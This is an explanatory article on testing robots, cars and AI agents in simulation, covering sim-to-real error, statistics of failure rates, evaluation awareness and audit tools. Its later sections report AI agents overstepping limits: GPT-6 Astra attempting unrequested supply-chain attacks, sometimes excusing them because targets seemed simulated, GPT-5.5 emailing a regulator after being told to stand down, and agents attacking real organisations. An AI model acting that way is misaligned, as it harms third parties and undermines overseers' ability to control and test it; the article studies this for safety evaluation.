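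But these errors were measured on recorded images, and no car drove using the converted ones. Each converted image was also made from a real one, so the shape of the road was already right, whereas a simulator has to model that shape. Similar steering does not guarantee similar driving either. In *Mind the Gap!*, the distributions of steering angles in the simulator and on the track were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the road differed.

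Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023), in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, reproduced in simulation the path of a single real flight, in which a drone flew about 20 m across an empty car park and avoided a cargo container. They searched for the size, position and angle of a simulated obstacle that would make the simulated drone follow the same path. Over ten searches from each of two starting points, the largest distance between the real and simulated paths averaged about 1.1 m. Repeated simulations of the same flight differed from each other by about as much, so a closer match was hardly possible.

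The searches found different obstacles that produced this match, so more than one obstacle can explain the same flight. These obstacles might affect the drone differently if the wind or the route changed. The researchers then looked for dangerous variations of another flight, which was itself simulated. By moving a second obstacle, they made the drone crash in about a quarter of simulations. A good match to one safe flight is little evidence that these crashes would happen in reality, because the simulator may be less accurate when the drone has to squeeze between two obstacles.

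Success rates are even less specific. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a drone that learned to navigate in simulation and then flew through three physical obstacle courses. It reached its goal in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights. The paper describes the lower success rates in the more cluttered courses as consistent with simulation. But four successes in six flights are compatible with a true rate from 30% to 90%, so a wide range of simulated results would have been consistent with them. Even identical success rates in simulation and in physical flights would not show that the drone fails in the same places in both.

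*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) is more cautious. Language models fly drones in simulation and in a netted cage, but the paper treats the real flights only as demonstrations that the system can work and never combines them with simulated flights when calculating rates. This is sensible for a handful of flights, but a tester who chooses physical runs carefully can use each one to correct many simulated results.

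### Predicting failures from a few hardware runs

Parashar and colleagues used 20 hardware runs of their robot arm and 30 of their racing car to predict where else each machine would fail. They first simulated 900 evenly spaced scenarios at several noise levels and marked the region where the simulated machine failed. They spread the first hardware runs across scenarios outside this region, favouring those in which the block would move widely or the car would steer hard, because these were more likely to expose new problems.

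They then fitted a Gaussian process to the simulated failures and the hardware results together, to predict the risk in untested scenarios. For each remaining hardware run, they picked a scenario the model predicted to be safe and far from those already tested, then refitted the model with the result.

The racing car's simulator, for example, left out sideways sliding, so the real car failed at lower speeds than the simulated one. When the real car fails at one speed, the model also raises the predicted risk at similar speeds and on similar bends, so a few real runs can move the whole boundary between safe and dangerous scenarios.

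The researchers checked the predictions with 20 random hardware runs of each machine:

| | Simulation only | Simulation and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: failures predicted correctly | 11% | 89% |
| Arm: safe runs predicted correctly | 91% | 82% |
| Car: failures predicted correctly | 36% | 100% |
| Car: safe runs predicted correctly | 100% | 100% |

The arm's percentages are consistent with nine failures and 11 safe runs. On those counts, the hardware data raised the number of failures predicted from one to eight and added one false alarm. The 95% interval for eight out of nine is 57% to 98%, so the hardware data clearly improved prediction, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

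The method tests the hardware in scenarios predicted to be safe, so it rarely checks a simulated failure, and spurious failures are likely to stay in the model. This matters little if the simulator is mostly too optimistic, as it was for both machines. If the simulator were pessimistic, the tester would also need to use some hardware runs to check simulated failures.

Each machine also had only two inputs, such as the car's speed and the width of its path. Twenty runs can cover two inputs fairly well. The motorway task of Shahrooei and colleagues has nine inputs, and trying every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take 2⁹ = 512 runs.

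### Bounding the gap between margins

Baheri and Kochenderfer's inequality limits how far a margin can change between two simulator settings. Suppose a tester had a similar bound, B, on the gap between the simulated and real margins:

|ρ_real(e) − ρ_sim(e)| ≤ B

If the simulated and real margins differ by at most B, a simulated failure with a margin below −B must also occur in reality, and a simulated margin above B guarantees a real pass. If B is 0.5 m, for example, a simulated margin of 0.8 m means a real margin of at least 0.3 m. With a simulated margin of 0.2 m, the real system could pass or fail, because its margin could be anywhere from −0.3 m to 0.7 m.

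In the 23 track runs of Fremont and colleagues, the track margin minus the simulated margin ranged from −3.9 m, in the missed failure, to +9.6 m, in a run where the car stayed over 14 m from the pedestrian. B would therefore have to be at least 9.6 m to cover every run. With B that large, even a direct hit in simulation would not establish a real failure, because distance cannot be negative and so the simulated margin cannot fall below −2.5 m.

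Separate bounds for the two directions are more useful. To support a claim of safety, a tester only needs to know how far the real margin can fall below the simulated one, which was 3.9 m in these runs. But the largest simulated margin in the seven scenarios was 3.45 m, so this bound could not confirm any of them as safe, including those the researchers picked as clearly safe.

The largest gap in a sample is not a true bound either. If a tester measures the gap in n random scenarios, the chance that the next random scenario has a larger one is

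1 / (n + 1)

With 23 scenarios this is about 4%, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 999 scenarios. The formula also assumes that the tester draws the next scenario the same way as the others. A guided search selects for simulator error, so the gap in the scenario it finds may well be larger than any in the random sample.

Another approach is to bound the difference between whole paths. Fremont and colleagues measured this with the Skorokhod distance, which allows small shifts in timing and takes the largest remaining difference, in metres or seconds. Two paths that match except for a 1 m displacement at one point have a distance of 1, as do two identical paths that start one second apart. If a tester could prove that this distance is always small, many requirements that hold in simulation by a wide enough margin would also hold in reality.

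To measure the gap between simulation and track, the researchers simulated each of four track runs five times, using the pedestrian's actual timing and movements. The average Skorokhod distance between the car's real and simulated paths was between 5 and 11, which they judged too large for any guarantee. A measure that averages over the whole path gave only 0.9 to 1.4, so the paths were much closer for most of the way than where they differed most. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed from each other, by Skorokhod distances of 1.1 to 3.7, and better physics alone would not remove that variation.

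### Correcting a large simulated sample

A tester can estimate the overall failure rate even if some simulated verdicts are wrong, as long as they know the simulator's average error. They can measure this error with paired runs, where they try the same random scenario in the simulator and in reality.

Suppose 10,000 random scenarios fail 5% of the time in simulation. The tester also makes 200 paired runs:

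| | Real pass | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated pass** | 186 | 2 |
| **Simulated failure** | 6 | 6 |

In these pairs, 12 scenarios (6%) fail in simulation and 8 (4%) fail in reality, so the simulator overstates the failure rate by two percentage points. Subtracting this from the result of the large sample gives

5% − 2% = 3%

To find the standard error, count each pair as +1 if it fails only in reality, −1 if it fails only in simulation, and 0 if the verdicts agree. Eight of the 200 pairs are not zero and the mean is −0.02, so the variance is 8 / 200 − 0.02² = 0.0396. Adding the small uncertainty from the 10,000 simulated runs gives a standard error of

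√(0.0396 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. If the tester had ignored the simulator and used only the 200 physical runs, the estimate would have been 4%, with a standard error of

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) = 0.014

This is also 1.4 points, so the 10,000 simulated runs have added no precision.

The reason is that the simulator and reality disagree on eight scenarios, the same number that failed in reality. When failures are fairly rare, the error of the corrected estimate depends mainly on the number of disagreements, while the error of the physical estimate depends on the number of real failures. The correction therefore helps when there are fewer disagreements than real failures. If eight scenarios had failed in each system, with seven failing in both, there would have been two disagreements. The corrected estimate would then have had a standard error of 0.7 points,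 and it would take about 700 physical runs to match that without the simulator.

The tester can get more from the original data by correcting simulated failures and simulated passes separately. Half of the simulated failures were real, and 2 of the 188 simulated passes were missed failures. Applying these shares to the large sample gives

500 × 6/12 + 9,500 × 2/188 = 250 + 101 = 351 failures

or 3.5%, with a standard error of about 1 point. This is better than the physical runs alone, though not by much.

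The size of the gain depends on the correlation r between the simulated and real verdicts. If the simulated sample is very large and the tester uses it in this way, n physical runs are worth about n / (1 − r²):

| Correlation | What 200 physical runs are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 313 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

The correlation r is 0.59 in the example and about 0.63 in the reconstructed verdicts for the small car with corrupted images. At 0.63, adding simulator runs would have made each physical lap as informative as about 1.7 laps alone. The correlation between Sorokin and colleagues' light and detailed simulators was close to zero, so even a million runs of the light simulator would have added almost nothing to an estimate of the detailed simulator's failure rate.

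Random pairs provide little information about rare failures. If one scenario in 10,000 fails in reality, 200 pairs have a 98% chance of containing no real failure. If none of the 200 fails in simulation either, every difference is zero, and the formula gives a correction of zero with no apparent error. But 200 passes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, 150 times the true rate.

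Choosing more of the pairs from the simulated failures, then weighting the results to correct for this, makes the estimate more precise. In the example, random selection would use about 10 of the 200 physical runs to test simulated failures. The best split would use about 40, which would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points. The other 160 would test simulated passes, because these make up 95% of the scenarios and include every failure the simulator missed.

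Even 200 physical runs are a lot for a full-size car. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their crossing and another half-day for around 25 runs. At that pace, 200 runs would take four days of driving after the set-up and would cover only one junction with one pedestrian.

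## When the simulator is itself a learned model

Some engineers train a model on recordings to generate the test world instead of writing a simulator by hand. A **world model** for a robot receives a camera image and the robot's next movement, then generates the images that should follow. The robot's controller responds to those images with another movement, and the cycle repeats. For an AI agent that works through text, a language model can write the replies that the agent would get from an email program, a database or a human user.

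The errors of a learned simulator are hard to anticipate. A tester who uses the "bicycle model" of a car knows that it can never show a skid, but a learned model comes with no list of what it leaves out. Its mistakes also look plausible, because it generates whatever its training data make likely. For example, if a gripper closes just beside a cup, the generated video may show the cup rising anyway, because cups usually rose after grippers closed in the training recordings.

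Accuracy also falls in situations that differ from the training data, and failures are often such situations. For example, recordings of ordinary traffic contain few collisions because drivers avoid them. A guided search for failures can therefore push a world model toward situations where its predictions are worst. Such a search favors simulator errors in any simulator, but in these situations there are more of them to find.

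Mistakes also accumulate, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. If a world model has a 1% chance per second of making an important mistake, such as making a pedestrian vanish, about 45% of one-minute runs (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) contain at least one such mistake.

Whether a run failed is also less certain. A conventional simulator stores every position, so an oracle can calculate the distance between car and pedestrian. Generated video contains only pixels, so a person or another model has to watch it and decide what happened. Suppose the video is perfect and 50 of 1,000 runs end in failure. A judge that recognises 90% of the failures and wrongly fails 5% of the good runs will report 45 real failures and about 48 spurious ones.

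### World models for robots and cars

Robotics researchers use world models mainly to compare controllers, which they call policies. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) generated video of robot arms and used a model that interprets images and text to judge whether each arm succeeded. Their world model ranked the policies in the right order and reproduced arm movements closely, but realistic contact with objects remained difficult. This is a serious weakness when looking for failures, because an arm often fails at the moment it touches something.

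*WorldEval* (2025) describes a video model trained on 1,400 recordings of a real robot. Over 1,000 physical trials showed a strong correlation between real and generated success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gives more detailed figures for six general-purpose policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. For each session, the world model generated the rest of the video from the first camera image and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged the result. The correlation between real and generated success rates across the six policies was 0.983.

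With only six policies, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998, so the relationship is strong but its exact strength is uncertain. The researchers also calculated the mean maximum rank violation, which was 0.002. This metric takes the largest gap in real success rate between each policy and any policy it was misranked against, then averages those gaps over all the policies. The six gaps therefore add up to 0.012, so any two misranked policies differed by at most about 1.2 percentage points in real success rate.

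A simulator can rank policies this well without predicting which sessions fail. A policy could fail in 36 of 90 real sessions and 36 of 90 generated ones, so that its two success rates match exactly. But if the real and generated failures are unrelated, only about 14 of the 36 generated failures (40%) would be in sessions that really failed, which is no better than picking sessions at random. All six policies could behave like this and the correlation would still be 1. The reliability percentage depends on the verdicts of individual sessions, so a table of the 540 paired verdicts would be more informative here than the correlation.

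If the test used actions from the physical sessions, the policies never had to respond to the generated video. A new policy does have to respond to it, so one wrong image can change every later action.

A correlation also ignores errors that affect all policies equally. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares two world models with a real robot on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box. Both models tended to make the tasks too easy. If every policy succeeds 20 percentage points too often in generated trials, the ranking is still perfect. But a policy that fails in 30% of real trials then fails in only 10% of generated ones, so recall cannot exceed one third. The sample was small, with five real runs for each policy and task, but making tasks too easy is the more dangerous error for safety testing.

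*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that predicted success rates do not always match real ones, though they help to rank policies. How well they rank policies may depend on which policies the researchers choose. In *RoboScape* (2025), the correlation with the reference system was 0.953, but that system was a conventional simulator rather than a physical robot. The policies were also versions of one controller saved at different stages of its training, and telling a half-trained controller from a finished one is easier than comparing two good ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. This warning applies to falsification because it looks for exactly these situations.

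The same survey lists policy evaluation among the uses of GAIA-3, a world model for driving. It also describes OmniDreams, which generates only what the car's sensors receive and leaves traffic and physics to a conventional simulator called AlpaSim. Because AlpaSim still tracks where every vehicle is, the learned model cannot invent some kinds of events, and the oracle can again calculate distances. However, a generated image may omit a pedestrian whom a real camera would have shown.

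### Language models that play the tools

For language-model agents, the usual starting point is ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023. An agent that can delete files or transfer money is dangerous to test on real accounts, and building a safe copy of every tool takes a lot of work. ToolEmu instead uses a language model to generate each tool's reply from the tool's description, the agent's command and the run so far. If the agent opens a folder, for example, the model generates a fictional list of files. Another language model reviews the finished run and judges whether the agent did something risky.

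*SafeAgent* (2025) describes a later system of this kind with two emulators. The standard one writes ordinary replies. The adversarial one also receives a description of what could go wrong and instructions to produce risky results, such as an email with a phishing link. It finds failures faster, but the tester can no longer tell how often such replies would occur in practice.

Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives the other 31.2% as the false positive rate of emulated tools. The reviewers judged whether a failure was realistic, so the 68.8% doesn't measure how often emulated tools behave like the real ones. An emulated reply from a bank's software, for example, can look realistic even if the real software would never send it.

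A later paper, *MCP-Persona* (2026), describes a direct comparison of simulated and real tools on single commands. For each recorded use of a real tool, the researchers reconstructed the tool's prior state, gave the simulated tool the same state and compared the replies. An emulator that had only the documentation tended to produce generic error messages, while the real tool returned specific codes. Simulated tools built from observations of the real ones gave replies about three times as similar to the real replies, on two measures of text similarity. The difference in error messages could affect a verdict, because an agent may stop when it receives a specific "permission denied" code but try another route after a vague error.

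In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), two agents attempted the same tasks with real online services and with simulated ones. They scored much lower when OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o simulated the services than when they used the real ones. When a model trained to imitate the services simulated them instead, the scores closely matched those from the real services. These are average scores for completing tasks, so, like the success rates of robot policies, they could match even if an agent failed at different tasks with the simulated services than with the real ones.

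Long runs are harder to simulate than single replies. If an agent moves a file, the emulator has to show the change when the agent next opens either folder. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests emulators, cites earlier evidence that language models predict a program's results less accurately as the number of connected changes grows. An agent may look careless only because an inconsistent emulator reports that it overwrote a file that did not exist a few steps earlier.

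These errors suggest that emulated tools mostly produce spurious failures, but emulated tools may also hide real failures. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis*, among benchmarks that cover similar risks, those with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so realism may not be the whole reason. Still, a low failure rate with emulated tools is weak evidence that the agent would be safe with real ones.

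### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a lane-keeping network, which may drive worse in a simulator because the images look different, a language model may recognise that it is in a test and act differently. It might follow rules more carefully because someone could be checking, or break them more freely because nobody can get hurt. An error in the simulator, such as a wrong date in an invented email, can then change the result by revealing the test, even if the error has nothing to do with the safety requirement.

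Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested **evaluation awareness**. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the precise purpose of a test of its behaviour. A model may remember a published benchmark, or it may infer from the context that someone is testing a particular skill. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) treats these as separate sources of awareness. More realistic text can make the inference from context less likely, but a model can still recognise a famous benchmark.

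Real software can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off environment. Despite the researchers' countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

The most thorough recent measurements concern Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits. AI companies include its results in the safety documents they publish with new models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor model receives a short brief for a test, writes a scenario, and then plays both the user and the tools over many turns. A judge model reads the transcript and scores how concerning the tested model's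 behaviour was.

Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some models voiced suspicion of a test in 17% to 21% of audits. They treat such rates as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In another study, models that compared an audit with a transcript of real use rated the audit as less realistic 95% of the time. That figure is closer to an upper bound, because asking for the comparison alerts the model.

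Counts of voiced suspicions are also less objective than they seem, because another language model usually does the counting. *Propensity Inference* (2026) checked the results of one such model by hand. The positive results for models from developers other than Anthropic were wrong or ambiguous.

To make audits more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor write four candidates for each turn. A copy of the tested model criticised each one, and the auditor revised it twice. The copy then chose the candidate that looked most like real use. Afterwards, the researchers asked the tested model to compare whole audits with real transcripts. The share of comparisons in which it found the audit more realistic was:

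| Tested model | Ordinary audit | Refined audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 14% | 23% |

A model that could not tell audits from real transcripts would choose the audit 50% of the time, so even the refined audits were easy to recognise. The comparison may exaggerate how easy they were. One set of real transcripts came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and a model could pick out an audit just because it involves something more dramatic. The gains from refinement could also be exaggerated, since the model that judged the audits had helped to write them.

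Making the audits more realistic raised the score for concerning behaviour for three models and lowered it for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits did not combine these conditions, and the model raised its concerns through normal channels. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic audits. It refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits but went along with harmful requests when the auditor made them part of routine work.

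The models may have behaved differently because the refined audits looked less like tests, or because the situations in them were different. The refined audits were longer and more gradual, and followed their briefs less closely. To separate the two explanations, audits would have to present the same choice at the same point and differ only in incidental details, such as the format of the tool replies.

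Ahlqvist and colleagues also used the extra computing time for a longer search, with 235 auditor turns spread over several branches instead of 30 turns in one. The branch with the most concerning behaviour scored higher than the refined audit but was much less realistic. This is the selection effect again, with realism in place of the simulated margin. A company that reports only its most alarming audit will tend to report one that the model could easily have recognised as a test.

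Better results are possible in a narrower setting. Souly's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a test environment whose transcripts no tested model could reliably distinguish from real use. But newer models may undo this progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Testers therefore have to measure realism again for each model, even if the simulator has not changed.

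### An unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs

In September 2026, AISI published a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test followed several incidents in which AI agents attacked real targets outside the cybersecurity exercises they were attempting. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated everything in the test, so no attack could reach a real system. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the intended victim uses.

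*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, written by a language model, in which an agent faces a difficult exercise, previous attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The instructions listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet. The researchers ran each scenario five times in a version of Petri, usually with Anthropic's Opus 5 simulating the tools. To see what the model would attempt, they switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity.

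Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios, however. Some runs ended before the model could try this, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

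Repetition rules out the possibility that Astra's attacks were a few freak results. Even if the five runs of each scenario always agreed, leaving only about 90 independent results, the 95% intervals would be 21% to 39% for Astra and 3% to 13% for Sol. Astra attacked more often in these scenarios and this simulator. But repetition can't rule out a simulation error that encourages attacks, because the same error can affect every run.

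Of the possible errors, Souly and colleagues are most concerned about the model's awareness of the simulation. They had improved the realism after early tests, for instance by letting the auditor go back and correct a mistake that Astra had noticed. Astra still often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and it sometimes justified attacking by saying they were artificial.

It is unclear how much this inflated the rate. Suppose Astra believed that half of the runs were simulated. If it attacked in 50% of those, it must have attacked in 8% of the others to reach 29.2% overall. If it attacked in only 10% of the runs it believed were simulated, because it expected someone to be checking, the rate in the others must have been 48%. The overall rate fits both cases, but the first suggests that Astra would attack less often in real use than in the tests, and the second suggests that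 it would attack more often.

Sorting the runs by what Astra wrote would not fully settle the matter, because its stated reasons may not be the real ones. Within a single run, it often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another. It also claimed that a string of characters was too short to be genuine, though its length was correct. Souly and colleagues suggest that Astra may have used the simulation as an excuse, and point out that the attacks broke the instructions whether or not the targets were real.

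The wording of those instructions had a large effect. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 (8%). The simulated user may have mattered too. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and each time it received an automated message to use its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs. A human supervisor might have refused, but an agent working unattended could easily receive the same message.

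The model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on what was likely to provoke an attack, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. If similar circumstances arose in one deployed task out of 10,000, and Astra behaved as it did in the simulation, about three tasks in 100,000 would lead to an attempted attack, before OpenAI's classifiers blocked any. The one in 10,000 is only an illustration, but converting the simulated rate into a real one requires some estimate of how often such circumstances arise. The paired correction used for physical machines is hardly an option here, because the matching real runs would expose real people to attack.

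A cyber exercise run by AISI in July 2026 provides an accidental comparison. AISI ran it 122 times with several models while the internet was reachable, and in 10 runs (8%) an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The most serious case involved an attempted supply-chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Willison quotes AISI as saying it is uncertain how far the model recognised its targets as real. The models and tasks were different, so the 8% can't be used to confirm or correct Astra's 29.2%, but the exercise shows that this type of failure can also happen outside a simulator.

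OpenAI's own simulation ranked its two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI cautions that evaluation awareness limits its results as well. Both rankings could still be correct, because most programming tasks offer no reason to attack anyone, while AISI's scenarios contained many temptations. OpenAI's test would be more informative for a company that uses Astra for routine programming, and AISI's for one that lets it work unsupervised on a hard security problem with internet access.

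## What simulated tests can show about safety

Simulated runs cannot establish every premise needed to conclude that a system is safe or unsafe. Engineers tend to conclude that it is unsafe when a run ends in failure, and safe when a long search finds no failure. The second conclusion depends on more premises that the runs cannot establish than the first does.

### From a failure to an unsafe system

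For a car at a pedestrian crossing, the first argument runs as follows:

1. In the simulator, the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian while it was moving.
2. The simulator is faithful in every respect that decided this verdict.
3. The scenario can happen on a real road.
4. The oracle judged the run correctly, and breaking the requirement is dangerous.
5. Therefore the real car is unsafe in this scenario.

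An engineer who is certain that the real car is safe can reverse the same argument and infer that premise 2, 3 or 4 is false. The failure alone shows that something is wrong with the system, the simulator, the scenario or the oracle, but not which. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a failed prediction in a laboratory experiment likewise counts against the whole group of assumptions behind it, including those about the instruments.

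Premise 2 can be true even if parts of the simulator are inaccurate. For example, a poor tyre model does not matter if the simulated car hit the pedestrian without braking or steering.

Premise 3 fails if the scenario is physically impossible. A simulated pedestrian who goes from standing still to 5 m/s in a single 0.1-second step has accelerated at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity.

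An oracle, the check that decides whether a simulated run passes, can give the wrong verdict even when it uses an official formula. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, defines the time to collision at a crossing as the car's distance from the pedestrian's line of movement divided by the car's speed. A car 4 m from that line at 10 m/s therefore has a time to collision of 0.4 seconds, even if the pedestrian has already reached the far pavement. An oracle that used only this formula and failed any run with a time to collision below 0.5 seconds would fail this harmless run.

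The conclusion also applies to only one scenario. The same regulation defines unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, so a real failure that arises once in a billion kilometres may not make a car unacceptable. Other requirements are absolute. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds a requirement that cars that park themselves avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. One confirmed counterexample shows that a car breaks such a rule.

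### From no failure to a safe system

The second argument is longer:

1. The search found no failure in the simulator.
2. If the simulator contained a failure, the search would have found it. This is the premise of coverage.
3. Wherever the real car would fail, the simulated car fails too. In other words, recall is 100%.
4. The tested range includes every situation the car will meet.
5. The oracle recognises every dangerous run.
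6. Therefore the real car is safe.

This argument works only if the simulator is right about every scenario in which the real car could fail, including those nobody has thought of. The argument from a failure depends on just one run, which the tester can inspect and perhaps recreate. An engineer can settle for the weaker conclusion that the car *rarely* fails, but premise 4 then becomes the claim that scenarios come up in the tests about as often as they do on the road.

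Small doubts about the premises add up. Suppose the car has a real fault. There is a 90% chance that the tested range includes situations that reveal it, an 80% chance that the simulator reproduces it, a 70% chance that the search reaches it, and a 95% chance that the oracle recognises it. If these are independent, the chance of finding the fault is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 48%

Suppose also that the engineers thought beforehand that such a fault was as likely as not, and that a car without one would always pass. A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of the fault from 50% to

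0.52 / (0.52 + 1) = 34%

A perfect search would raise the 70% to 100%, and the chance of finding the fault to 68%. The probability of an undetected fault would still be 0.32 / 1.32 = 24%. More searching cannot lower it further, because the remaining doubt comes from the range of scenarios, the simulator and the oracle.

### The weight of one verdict

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 scenarios at random from ordinary traffic, and the real car is unsafe in 2% of them. The simulator reports a failure in 80% of the unsafe scenarios and in 10% of the safe ones:

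| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulator reports a failure** | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| **Simulator reports a pass** | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A scenario that fails in the simulator is unsafe with a probability of 160 / 1,140 = 14%. One that passes is unsafe with a probability of 40 / 8,860 = 0.45%. The 80% is the share of unsafe scenarios that fail in the simulator, not the chance that a reported failure is real. That chance is much lower because there are 49 times as many safe scenarios as unsafe ones, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real failures.

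Odds give the same result. Before the run, the odds that the scenario is unsafe are 2 to 98. A failure is 80 / 10 = 8 times as likely in an unsafe scenario as in a safe one, so it raises the odds to 16 to 98, a probability of 14%. This factor of 8 is the **likelihood ratio**, which measures how strong the verdict is as evidence, separately from what the tester believed before. For a pass, the ratio is 20 / 90 = 0.22.

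A verdict with the same weight can lead to very different conclusions, depending on how good the car already is:

| Scenarios that are truly unsafe | Chance that a reported failure is real | Chance that a pass is a missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |

Most of the failures a simulator finds in an early prototype are real. After years of repairs, more than 99 in 100 of the failures the same simulator finds are spurious, although it has become no less accurate. Engineers who remember when its failures were mostly real may then trust it too much, and those who have investigated a hundred false alarms may dismiss the next real failure.

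Reducing a simulator's false alarms from 10% to 1% raises the chance that a reported failure is real from 14% to 62%, but hardly changes the chance that a passed scenario is safe. Raising recall, the share of unsafe scenarios the simulator detects, from 80% to 98% cuts the chance that a passed scenario is unsafe to about a tenth, but raises the chance that a reported failure is real only to 17%. A team that wants a dependable list of bugs should therefore reduce false alarms first, while one that wants to argue for safety should improve recall.

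These figures apply only to scenarios drawn at random. A guided search also selects for simulator error, so the tester has to measure its precision on a sample of the failures it finds.

### What zero failures permits

Random tests without any failures do support a numerical claim. If the car fails in a share p of scenarios, the chance that it passes n independent random runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of n passes in a row is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

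(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. After 1,000 passes, the limit is 0.3%. To show a failure rate below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million passes. At 30 seconds each, these would take 1,042 days on one computer but about 25 hours on 1,000 computers, so with enough computers the number of runs seldom limits the argument.

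The limit applies to failures in the simulator. If recall is 80%, the simulated failure rate is at least 0.8 times the real one, so 1,000 passes are consistent with a real rate of up to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.37%. If recall is 10%, which is close to some of the values measured between light and detailed simulators, the real rate could be as high as 3%. At 10% recall, three million passes would support a limit of about one in 100,000, not one in a million. A tester who knows only that recall is between 10% and 80% has to use 10%.

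The limit on the failure rate can also be wrong if the tests have a different mix of scenarios from real driving. Suppose the car fails in 10% of rainy scenarios and never in dry ones, and it rains in 10% of real driving but only 1% of the tests. The car then fails in 1% of real scenarios and 0.1% of simulated ones, so it has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If it passes them all, the tester would report a limit of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate.

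The calculation does not hold for adaptive search, because its runs are not independent draws from one distribution. For example, a search might start with 100 random scenarios, find a near miss in which the pedestrian sets off late, and spend the next 900 runs on variations of it. If all 1,000 pass, the last 900 give good evidence about pedestrians who set off late but almost none about cyclists or fog. Only the 100 random runs fit the formula, and they give a limit of 3%. A tester who deliberately draws dangerous scenarios more often can correct for this by weighting each result, but needs to know the probability of every draw. Most guided searches do not provide that probability.

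If engineers fix every failure among 1,000 simulated scenarios and rerun the same 1,000 until all pass, they have fitted the car to those scenarios. The car needs to pass 1,000 new ones before they can claim a failure rate below 0.3%.

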